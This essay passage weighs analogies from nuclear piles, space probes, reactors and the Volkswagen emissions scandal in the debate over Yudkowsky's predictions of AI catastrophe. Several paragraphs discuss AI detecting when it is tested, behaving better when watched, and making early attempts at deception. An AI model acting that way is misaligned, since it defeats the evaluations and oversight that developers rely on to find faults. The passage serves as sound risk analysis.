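Each side can appeal to Chicago Pile-1. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a pile just past the critical point behaves quite differently from all the smaller ones, which supports Yudkowsky's expectation of a sharp change. But Fermi's team worked out where that point was from measurements on the smaller piles. They could apply what they learned from those piles because they had a theory that covered behavior both below and above the critical point.

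Unlike uranium, AI may also recognise when it is being tested. The commenter from the AI Futures Project compares this to a spacecraft whose software can detect tests and act on that information, but whose code engineers can't read. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. People had written that software deliberately, but the case shows that a long record of passed tests proves little when the system can detect the tests.

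Kraus questions whether there will be a sharp division between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. If AI's abilities grow gradually, developers may see early attempts at deception while they can still correct them. That seems a fair reason to expect useful warnings, but the warnings may not reveal every important fault, and competing companies may not stop to fix what they find.

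### Probes and reactors as a comparison group

Kraus also argues that comparisons with probes and reactors may mislead, because no earlier technology is a clear precedent for superhuman AI. But superhuman AI does resemble them in some ways. A team can't reach a probe to repair it, and can't fully reproduce mission conditions beforehand. Reactors can change faster than their operators can react, and may run for years before a latent fault causes an accident.

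The failure rates in these fields, however, don't support near-certainty of disaster. Of 47 launches to Mars, 21 failed outright, but only one of the 15 since 2000 did. Yudkowsky himself writes that aerospace engineers' methods produce probes that "succeed more often than not". A one-in-ten chance of human extinction would be an excellent reason not to proceed, but it is far from the almost certain disaster he predicts. To justify that prediction, he has to rely on his other claims, that AI is much less well understood and that the change from safe tests to real use is much larger than in these fields.

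Failure also means something different in the AI debate, which is about a failure so severe that nobody can recover. Many faults in an AI might leave it useless or annoying without making it dangerous, just as most faults in a reactor reduce its output without melting the core. Yudkowsky accepts that some errors would be mild but thinks a severe one is the likely result of building something vastly smarter than humanity. Records of probes can't settle whether he is right, because no probe has had goals of its own.

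Some differences between AI and earlier engineering projects make AI look easier to get right. Developers can run an AI millions of times before releasing it, save copies and return to an earlier version, while NASA had only one Mars Observer. Other differences make AI look harder, because an AI, unlike a valve, might behave better when engineers are watching. We can't tell from the engineering records which of these differences matters more. Failures of probes and reactors are good evidence that skilled, careful teams can miss a fatal fault, but a poor basis for estimating how likely that is with superhuman AI.
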